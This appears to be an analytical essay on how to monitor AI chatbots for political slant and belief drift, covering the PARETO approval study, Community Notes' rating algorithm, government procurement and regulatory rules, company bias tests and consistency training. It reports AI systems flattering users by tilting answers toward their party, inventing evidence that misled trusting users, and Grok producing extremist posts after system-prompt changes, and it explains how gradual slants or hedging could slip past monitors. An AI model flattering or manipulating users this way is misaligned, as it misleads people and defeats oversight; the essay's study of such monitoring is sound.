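Suppose two groups take opposite sides on an issue. For any answer, let s₁ be the first group's average approval and s₂ the second group's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other possible answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier where s₁ = s₂, a point that Stray and colleagues call maximum equal approval.

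The definition needs both conditions. If it required only equal approval, an answer that everybody disliked equally would count as neutral. The frontier condition alone would allow skilful advocacy for one side, because any change that pleased opponents would reduce approval among supporters. Together, the conditions allow only one level of approval. If two answers each had equal approval from both sides but one scored higher, both groups would prefer the higher-scoring answer, so the other could not be on the frontier.

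Nobody can test every possible answer, so the researchers consider only the ones they have tested. They keep those that no other tested answer beats and pick the one with the smallest gap between s₁ and s₂.

### How people rated the answers

Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The researchers used a standard survey question on each issue to sort participants into sides. They also adapted ten questions per issue, ranging from neutral to heated, from Reddit posts. Five AI models answered every question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote a one-sided answer for each side and a balanced one, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

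This produced 1,600 answers. Each of the 7,434 participants read four of them, without knowing which model had written them, and rated each on seven statements such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval, where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". The last column gives the share of issues on which each kind of answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

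| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

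The default answers of four of the five models appealed more to liberals than to conservatives, GPT's most of all. Grok's default answers were as even as the balanced answers on average, but both sides liked them less, so they were almost never on the frontier. Grok's answers also leaned in different directions on different issues, for example towards the liberal side on abortion and the conservative side on deportation, and these leans offset each other in the average.

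People's approval of the balanced answer was, surprisingly, less than 10% lower on average than their approval of an answer that argued only for their own side. The drop was larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Some participants objected to seeing the other side at all, including one who wrote that school vouchers did not have two sides.

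Stray and colleagues deliberately asked only about questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. PARETO's results therefore can't show whether approval from both sides would identify the correct answer to a factual dispute.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes applies cross-group approval to facts. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Until February 2022, X displayed a note if the share of raters who found it helpful reached a set threshold. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) puts that threshold at 84%. One side could get its notes displayed by outnumbering the other, so X switched to an algorithm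 that selects notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree.

The algorithm predicts every rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, f_u, matches the note's, f_n. It is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and searches for the values that best predict those ratings.

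*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that the algorithm penalizes large values of helpfulness (i_n) five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. It therefore attributes ratings to shared viewpoint where possible, and i_n captures only the approval that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. X displays a note if i_n is at least 0.40, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The deployed system adds further checks.

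For a small example, take 100 raters of average leniency, 90 on the left (f_u = −1) and 10 on the right (f_u = +1), and a baseline of 0.4. Two notes each get 90 "helpful" ratings and 10 "not helpful" ones:

- Note A: all 90 left-wing raters find it helpful and all 10 right-wing raters don't. The best fit is a viewpoint of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.1. The formula then predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, exactly as observed.
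- Note B: 81 of the 90 left-wing raters and 9 of the 10 right-wing raters find it helpful. Viewpoint explains nothing, so f_n is zero and helpfulness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

The majority rule would have displayed both notes. The new algorithm displays only note B.

In the United States, the viewpoint scores that the Community Notes algorithm learns correspond closely to party. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had scores on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on Democrats' posts had scores on the other.

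### Accuracy, coverage and delay

The evidence on accuracy is mostly favourable. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme, cite a 2024 study in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), an AI evaluator disagreed with human raters about the correctness of 14% of the health notes they had found helpful. Two human experts examined 89 of the apparent errors and traced them to misread sources, overgeneralization and sources that did not support the note.

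It is less clear that the new algorithm is the reason for the notes' accuracy. Bertani and colleagues asked independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Coverage is the bigger weakness. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, up to March 2025, X displayed 12% of the Community Notes that called a post misleading. Raters reached a negative consensus on 3%, and the other 85% never got a verdict. Around the 2024 US presidential election, X displayed 6.9% of election-related notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes in that period. The British, French and German elections they studied showed smaller gaps in the same direction. By contrast, X displayed 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, problems that annoy people on both sides.

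Notes also arrive late. Half of those displayed in early 2025 took more than 15 hours to appear after the original post, while Bertani and colleagues cite a half-life of about six hours for reposts. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared, partly because display attracted negative ratings from people who usually disagreed with the note's author. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note refuting a rumour about Jacqueline Kennedy that was rated helpful within about three hours. The account that had posted the rumour then asked its 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and the note lost its helpful status about a day later.

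AI has increased the supply of notes. In June 2026, a single AI writer built by the Community Notes team produced 52% of the notes X displayed, although human raters still decided which notes appeared. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with human ones. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI's notes helpful more often than the human ones, though the difference was smallest among raters on the right. The raters' comments suggest that the AI used more neutral language and better sources.

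However, Miller and colleagues trained one of their writing models on what raters had previously found helpful. A model trained this way learns whatever wins approval, which includes good sourcing but may also include a tone that makes errors harder to notice. We can't use the 97% accuracy figure to judge how much this matters, because it predates AI-written notes.

### Judging answers instead of beliefs

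A monitor based on approval would show a sample of the system's answers to a panel with members from both sides. Its null hypothesis could be that the two sides' average approval differs by no more than 0.05 and that neither average is below 0.6. If users changed their minds after reading answers that both sides approved of, the monitor would not flag the drift, however large it was.

The panels could be fairly small. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 390 raters per side, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two groups. Detecting a gap of 0.12, the size of GPT's default lean, would take about 70. An assistant that made a courteous and accurate case for one party would pass a check of its claims and tactics, but it would probably have a gap of about 0.27, like the one-sided answers in PARETO, and 15 raters per side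 could detect that.

The ratings must not come from the users themselves. Suppose a flattering system gives conservatives conservative answers and liberals liberal ones. If each user rates only the answer she receives, the PARETO averages imply approval of 0.74 and 0.75, higher than the balanced answer gets from either side. Having both sides rate every answer exposes the flattery, but only if the operators calculate the gap in approval between the sides for each answer separately. Averaged over all answers, approval would be about 0.6 from each side, with almost no gap.

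Rating answers one at a time also misses steering that builds up over months through what the AI mentions or leaves out. Operators could reduce this problem by showing the panel whole conversations, or by comparing users with a group who got only answers that both sides had approved in advance. The comparison would still depend on the two sides approving the right answers.

### Agreement as evidence of truth

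Approval from both sides is evidence that a claim is true only if false claims are more likely than true ones to be unwelcome to at least one side. Suppose, for example, that the two sides judge independently, and that each approves of 20% of the claims it finds unwelcome and 80% of the others.

| Claim | First side approves | Second side approves | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, unwelcome to nobody | 80% | 80% | 64% |
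| True, unwelcome to the second side | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| False, unwelcome to the second side | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| False, but plausible to both sides | 80% | 80% | 64% |

The standard works well against partisan falsehoods, but it can't distinguish them from inconvenient truths. It also passes errors that neither side has a reason to look for. The faulty health notes in *Beyond the Crowd* may be an example, since a misread medical source might not offend either side. An evasive answer could pass in the same way. Maximum equal approval gives some protection, because an evasive answer is no longer on the frontier if both sides prefer a more informative one.

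Stray and colleagues reply that few real controversies are purely factual. People disagree about which sources to trust, and what looks like a dispute over facts is often a dispute over how to interpret them. They also hypothesize that each side would object to the other's misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for future work to test. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data offer some support. In the United States, X displayed 21.3% of notes that cited professional fact-checkers, well above the average, and 26.9% of such notes by right-leaning authors.

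This reply is convincing for errors that hurt one side, because that side has a motive to find them. It is much weaker for errors that both sides find plausible, and participants in the experiments with expert persuaders could not tell when claims were wrong.

The other main defence is that neutrality exists to maintain trust. Stray and colleagues would rather have one information source that everyone trusts than several that hostile groups each trust separately. They found that approval correlated with trust and willingness to use the model again. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* finds that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes, while criticizing the system as slow and less rigorous than professional fact-checking. Trust may be a good goal for a public information service, but it isn't enough for a monitor, because the conspiracy experiments showed that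 people can come to trust an AI that has just misled them.

Operators should therefore treat a lack of agreement as inconclusive, much as Community Notes does with most of its notes. This would avoid accusing a system of manipulation for giving one side accurate but unwelcome information. It would also mean the monitor produces no verdict on many of the most disputed questions.

An answer key built from displayed notes would also leave out confirmations that a post is accurate, because X's rules don't allow such notes to appear under posts. Volunteers had written 2,981 of them anyway. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 29,294 posts that people had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify. When Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. Only 3.3% of all the posts had a displayed note. A monitor relying on displayed notes could catch a system that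 spread falsehoods, but not one that made users doubt things that were true.

### Who counts as a side

The result also depends on how the operators divide people up. An answer about vaccine safety might get an approval of 0.9 from people who trust health agencies and 0.3 from people who don't. If half of each political party trusts the agencies, both parties give the answer an average of 0.6, so there is no gap between them. The same ratings show a gap of 0.6 if the operators group people by trust instead.

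Community Notes seems to have this problem. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the Community Notes model to 213 million ratings and found a second division among raters, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the notes in the second group may simply have been worse. Even with the second dimension in the model, X would still have to decide whether to display such notes. Requiring agreement on both dimensions would make the rule stricter, and accepting agreement on either would make it looser.

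PARETO sorts people into sides separately on each issue instead of using a single left–right division. This is sensible because views on subjects such as labour unions and the death penalty correspond poorly to that division. But the researchers chose the question that defined the sides, and they assumed there were two.

For issues with more than two positions, they suggest a rule from voting theory. If the operators allow k sides in a population of n people, the rule guarantees representation to every like-minded group of at least n/k people. With four sides, a group needs a quarter of the population. Guaranteeing representation to a group of 5% would take 20 sides, and few answers could satisfy all of them. The people who know the most about a factual question may be a much smaller group than 5%, as with toxicologists in a dispute about a food additive, who would be too few to qualify as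 a side.

Stray and colleagues accept that the rule represents people rather than ideas. They point out that equal approval gives the smaller side as much weight as the larger one, which helps minorities that are big enough to count. They answer the objection that equal treatment favours whoever is already powerful by saying that people often disagree about which side is the powerful one. They also argue that a dangerous idea with enough believers to cause a public controversy is no longer fringe, and that excluding its supporters could turn them against democracy. They would still make exceptions, such as for incitement to violence.

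Minorities can also lose influence by adapting to the majority. Since September 2022, Community Notes contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between how they rated a note and how closely its viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that raters had started to anticipate the verdict. Bertani and colleagues had found a similar decline in polarization after the switch to the new algorithm, and suggest that it may have encouraged people to look beyond their own side. It is hard to tell from ratings alone whether people have become fairer or learned what the system rewards.

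A monitor's operators can avoid this problem by paying panel members the same whether or not they agree with the others. They can also recruit a representative panel instead of relying on volunteers. On Community Notes, a small and unusually polarized minority casts a disproportionate share of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). Small language communities have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X displayed 7.8% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the difference disappeared once they adjusted for the number of ratings per note.

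## Who sets the reference answers: governments and AI companies

Governments and AI companies already have standards for how AI systems should handle disputed questions. Governments can enforce theirs through contracts and fines, and companies can enforce theirs through training. Anyone who builds a drift monitor will probably adopt one of these standards or have to justify departing from it.

### The US order on federal purchases

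In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the language models that US agencies buy. It has two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
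- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order applies only to what the government buys. But Stray and colleagues note that AI companies responded by tuning their models against neutrality tests, so a rule for federal purchases can also affect the chatbots the public uses.

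Neither principle supplies reference answers, but the order takes sides on some disputed matters. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question, and an official could read a fair summary of the research as promoting a dogma. The order names no dogma associated with the right. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". A Brookings commentary questions what freedom from ideological dogmas would mean in practice.

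The two principles may also conflict. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Fulay and others, who found that training models to be truthful made them lean left. The truthfulness data may have been slanted, or the facts in it may have favoured the left more often. Either way, a company that worked hard on the first principle could violate the second.

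The budget office then had to turn the principles into purchasing rules. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to request at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, instructions for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and for the vendor's own bias tests, such as ones that use pairs of political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

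Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation also means the government has no reference answers of its own and accepts those the vendor built into its test.

### What reached the contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, wrote the principles into a standard contract clause that went through three versions in 2026. The first was GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the second. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the third, which took effect on 19 October. The last column gives the contractor's liability for the cost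 of shutting the system down if the government ends the contract for cause.

| Version | Contractor's duty | Treatment of ideology | Shutdown costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March draft | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both principles | No favouring of dogmas, with DEI as the example | Reasonable costs, no cap |
| June draft | Ensure both principles | No favouring of dogmas, no example | Capped at a share of the contract's value |
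| Final clause | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | No ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the neutrality language. She told FedScoop that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was (*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less relieved, because "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

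The government's own tests could matter more than the contractor's duty. Under the March draft, GSA could test a model at any time against benchmarks it did not have to disclose. The June draft required disclosure only if the government cited bias as a reason for acting against the contractor. A company facing such a test would have to guess the reference answers. If an agency asked a chatbot where COVID-19 came from, the chatbot could describe the split among intelligence agencies and so acknowledge uncertainty, as all three versions require. An official who used the White House's position as the reference answer could still mark it down.

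The final clause also requires contractors to report within seven days any material change that increases a model's bias. This is the closest the US rules come to monitoring, but each version of a model is measured against the previous one, so a company that introduced a slant in small steps might never have to report it.

### Europe's harm test and China's answer key

The EU's AI Act defines illegal manipulation by its techniques and effects rather than by a list of true answers. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company can break the rule without intending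 to, and open persuasion that respects people's autonomy remains legal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 therefore permits belief drift of any size until it leads to a harmful decision. The article would suit a case against a chatbot that used false urgency to push people into a ruinous investment better than it would suit the conspiracy experiments. In those experiments, the AI that invented evidence used a deceptive technique and raised belief by 12 to 14 points, but a regulator would still have to show that people then did something harmful.

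Regulators could use a comparison group to estimate how many people would have decided differently without the AI, though not which ones. Harm is harder to establish without a reference answer. A chatbot that pressures people into taking a supplement harms them if the supplement is dangerous, but people who disagree about the supplement's safety will also disagree about whether the chatbot did harm. Elections are harder still, because a regulator can't count a vote for the wrong candidate as harm without deciding which candidate is wrong.

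China's government goes much further in setting the answers. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services require content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard set tests for these rules. A company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those sampled. It needs another 500 that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. A monitor built on such rules would have a clear reference answer for many disputed questions. But it would not flag any movement towards the official position, and it would flag a system that accurately reported evidence against that position.

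### How companies test themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all published results from their own tests of political bias. The tests measure different things.

OpenAI's test, described in October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic's question is worded in five ways, from a heated liberal version to a heated conservative one. A model grades each answer for five faults: stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's heated language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of bias.

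Phan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's test scores one answer at a time, so it can miss bias that becomes apparent only when answers are compared. In their example, GPT-5.5 gave two answers that might each look reasonable alone. It gave a long list of harms when asked to criticize Christianity, but when asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a more limited critique.

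Anthropic's test, from November 2025, compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, such as a request to argue that the Democrats' approach to health care is better and a request to argue that the Republicans' is. A grading model judges whether the two answers help both sides equally well. Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

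Meta had presented Llama 4 as a clear improvement seven months earlier. It said the model refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7%, and that it answered one side while refusing the other less than 1% of the time. A model can answer both sides and still write better essays for one of them, which may be why Llama 4 did well on Meta's measure and poorly on Anthropic's.

Stray and colleagues object that all three tests are proprietary and poorly explained, reduce politics to the American left and right, and don't ask people on either side to judge the answers. The first objection applies less to Anthropic's test, because Anthropic published its prompts, which allowed Phan and colleagues to run the test on newer models.

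### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also built a test. It has 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model must argue both for and against each subject. One judge model compares the two answers in a pair, checks them for 38 manipulative techniques such as selective caveats and unrepresentative examples, and produces a "sentiment consistency" score. Another judge rates how helpful each answer is.

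The two scores detect different ways to game the evaluation. A model that hedges everything treats both sides alike but helps nobody, while one that adopts the slant of each user's request is very helpful but manipulative in both directions.

They then used both ideas to train Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each topic in the sentiment training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer as anchors. It then rated Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and answers at the midpoint earned the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score instead of adding the two, so that a balanced but useless answer earned nothing. On a separate set of prompts, the model was rewarded only for helpfulness. Training used about 1,000 prompts in total.

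The table shows the results, including those on Anthropic's paired test. GPT-5.5 was the judge for the middle two columns.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness | Anthropic's paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
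| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Training improved all three scores, and the models ranked similarly when other judges scored them. But GPT-5.5 gets 90% on one test of even treatment and 38% on another, so a company can look neutral or biased depending on which score it publishes.

Phan and colleagues call the helpfulness score "helpfulness consistency", which is misleading because the score averages the ratings of individual answers. A model that always helped the left and never the right would get 50%, as would a model that half-helped everyone. A score of 95% implies that both sides got help, but a model could score in the seventies while helping one side much more than the other.

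The greater weakness, which Phan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the anchors define what counts as balanced. Suppose slant could be measured from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and Gemini's left-leaning anchor was at −4 and its right-leaning one at +8. The model would learn to answer at +2, and the judge would rate that as neutral. The team checked the quality of anchors from several models before choosing Gemini, but have not tested anchors written by people. They note that the midpoint on an issue may not be the consensus, and suggest that developers might aim for the views of a citizens' assembly instead.

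No users took part, so the experiment shows that training can make a model's answers more even, but not how this affects belief drift.

### What equal treatment assumes

The paired tests all have a similar null hypothesis, that an honest system treats the two sides alike. This is right if the evidence on both sides is equally good, but otherwise equal treatment misleads people in the same way as a strictly balanced briefing.

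Suppose six independent studies have tested whether a food additive causes cancer, each with a 70% chance of getting the right answer, and only one found a link. A user who starts out 30% confident that the additive causes cancer should drop to 1.4% after hearing about all six. If a system cites one study from each side, she stays at 30%, even though it has told her nothing false and has treated the sides identically.

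A paired test would favour that system over an honest one. If asked to argue each side, an honest system would write a long, confident case that the additive is safe and a short, hedged case that it isn't, and a grader might count the difference as bias. The pairs in Phan and colleagues' test have the same problem. Equally harsh criticism of Obama and Reagan is fair only if their records are equally open to criticism, and people disagree about that for political reasons.

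Phan and colleagues reply that their training targets only the contested gap between left-leaning and right-leaning framings, and leaves consensus positions alone. This helps with settled facts, but not when people dispute whether something is settled, as they did in 2020 with a laboratory origin for COVID-19.

Operators can avoid needing a reference answer about the real world by testing models on invented evidence. For example, they could give a model the same fictional report about a senator's expenses, changing only the senator's party, and ask how serious the offence was. Because the evidence is the same, any consistent difference in the answers is bias. Phan and colleagues cite a study of this kind by Huff and Lucas, who found that models were more likely to classify a hypothetical attack as terrorism if the attacker was Muslim or right-wing than if he was Christian or left-wing. But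 this kind of test only measures whether a model has a double standard, and a model without one can still get the facts wrong.

Equal treatment is easier to defend for questions of value, such as whether taxes should be higher. But most political questions mix values with facts, and a grader that gives one score for the whole answer can't apply a different standard to each part.

### When the chatbot knows who is asking

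Researchers usually run such tests through a programming interface, where the model has no information about the user. In Princeton CITP's pre-election audit of 160 ChatGPT users, turning on the chatbot's memory moved its answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

This is a small tilt, less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale the two AI judges used. Answers with memory were at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. The difference between memory on and off was largest for local election news, such as what happened at a particular rally. The results are preliminary, and the shift among Republicans was not statistically clear on its own.

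Democrats' answers moved 0.11 standard deviations to the left and Republicans' moved 0.08 to the right. A test of average slant would almost certainly miss these opposite shifts, because in an audience with equal numbers of each, the average shift would be 0.015 to the left.

Checks of tone and sources would also miss the difference in slant. ChatGPT described the candidates just as positively or negatively with memory on as with it off, and the websites it cited leaned no further to either side. The researchers infer that the difference came from what the answers emphasized. But one simple measure did change. For Democratic users, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% with memory on.

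It is unclear whether the US order would permit this. The order lets developers include partisan judgments that the user prompts, but someone who mentioned a union job to ChatGPT in March has not asked for a slanted account of a rally in October. Some of the tilt may also be harmless, if the chatbot gives a user more about the issues she usually asks about. A slant rating can't distinguish that from flattery, so the researchers would need to measure whether users with memory on ended up better informed.

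### How quickly a company can change the answers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how directly an owner can intervene. Musk has said that he wants its chatbot, Grok, to seek the truth as far as possible. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly since 2016. Musk called the answer "objectively false", said Grok was parroting the traditional media, and added that he was working on it.

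Early the following month, xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt telling it to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologized and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. Soon afterwards, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the prompt again to stop this.

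Grok's owner was judging a disputed factual question and had the power to change the answer for every user at once. He may have been right about some of the media's errors, but his judgement had no independent check, and the fix had effects that xAI evidently didn't foresee.

xAI has been more open than most of its competitors in one respect. It began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorized change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The US order allows vendors to meet its transparency requirement by disclosing such prompts. Disclosure lets outsiders see an instruction to distrust the media, but they can't see a slant that comes from training. It also doesn't show how far either one moves users' beliefs.

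### Who should have the job

As the COVID-19 example showed, the same drift can look innocent or suspicious depending on the reference probability, q. A company that had already seen the drift could choose q to clear its system, or a hostile official could choose it to condemn the system. Q should therefore be chosen before any data are seen, by someone with nothing to gain from either verdict.

Governments fail the second condition on many important questions. They are parties to the disputes over the origin of COVID-19, the effects of tariffs and the conduct of wars. Their advantages are that voters can remove them and that they can compel companies to hand over data. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks even the softened GSA clause leaves a little room for an official to coerce a vendor, though he considers it better balanced than the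 drafts.

Companies know their systems best, and only they can currently survey users on a large scale. But they are grading their own products, which *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compares to a company auditing its own accounts. Companies also answer to anyone who can hurt them commercially, and in 2026 that included the federal government as a customer. Facebook's reversal on COVID-19 shows that a company's reference answer can change within four months.

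Goldfarb and colleagues propose using independent experts instead. They interview senior practitioners with different viewpoints, turn their reasoning into written standards, and train AI judges to apply them. They report good agreement on whether news answers were neutral, with a score of 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Most of them work at Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations, so they have a stake in the argument too.

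Agreement among experts who follow the same guidelines also shows only that the guidelines are clear. In Wilde, Fisher and colleagues' *NewsBench* (2026), which applies the method to news, agreement about types of source rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the researchers refined the guidelines. Those guidelines contain contestable choices. They classify Al Jazeera as state-controlled and the BBC as independent. They also reserve "false" for claims that the evidence clearly contradicts and mark everything else "true", including legitimately disputed claims. A monitor using that rule would catch fabricated claims, but it would pass both a system that told every user that COVID-19 came from a laboratory and one that told every user it didn't.

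Experts are also least reliable on disputed questions, where a monitor most needs them, because these questions provide little feedback. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that expertise develops when people get regular feedback on their judgements and breaks down in areas such as long-range political prediction. When experts still disagree deeply after discussion, Goldfarb and colleagues' procedure ends in a majority vote, which discards the disagreement needed to set an interval null.

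Courts have better procedures for handling disagreement. Judges hear both sides, publish their reasons and can be overruled on appeal. They already decide whether a damaging claim about a person is false, and Phan and colleagues note that AI companies have an incentive to avoid defamation liability. But courts are slow and act only when someone sues, which a user who hasn't noticed being steered won't do. Courts are probably more useful for restraining the other candidates than for setting reference answers themselves. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the US Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". A government has more freedom when choosing what to buy.

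The remaining option is to let users set their own standard. This respects their autonomy and gives nobody power over other people's beliefs. But a chatbot that adapts to each user's standard may tell people what they already think. Participants in the conspiracy experiments also came to trust an AI that had misled them. Users are better placed to report problems than to judge them. Vought's guidance includes a modest version of this, requiring agencies to let staff report answers that violate the principles.

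Splitting the job looks better than giving it all to one institution. A panel of experts chosen by opposing sides could set a range for q in advance and publish its reasons. An outside evaluator could run the test with data that the law requires the company to provide, and courts could hear complaints that the evaluator or the company had broken the rules. The evaluator would have to keep each set of test questions secret until it was replaced, because companies would otherwise train their models on the questions, but it could release the set afterward. A government or company that rejected the panel's range could publish its own range and the resulting verdict, so that everyone could see whether the alarm depended on who had chosen the reference answer.
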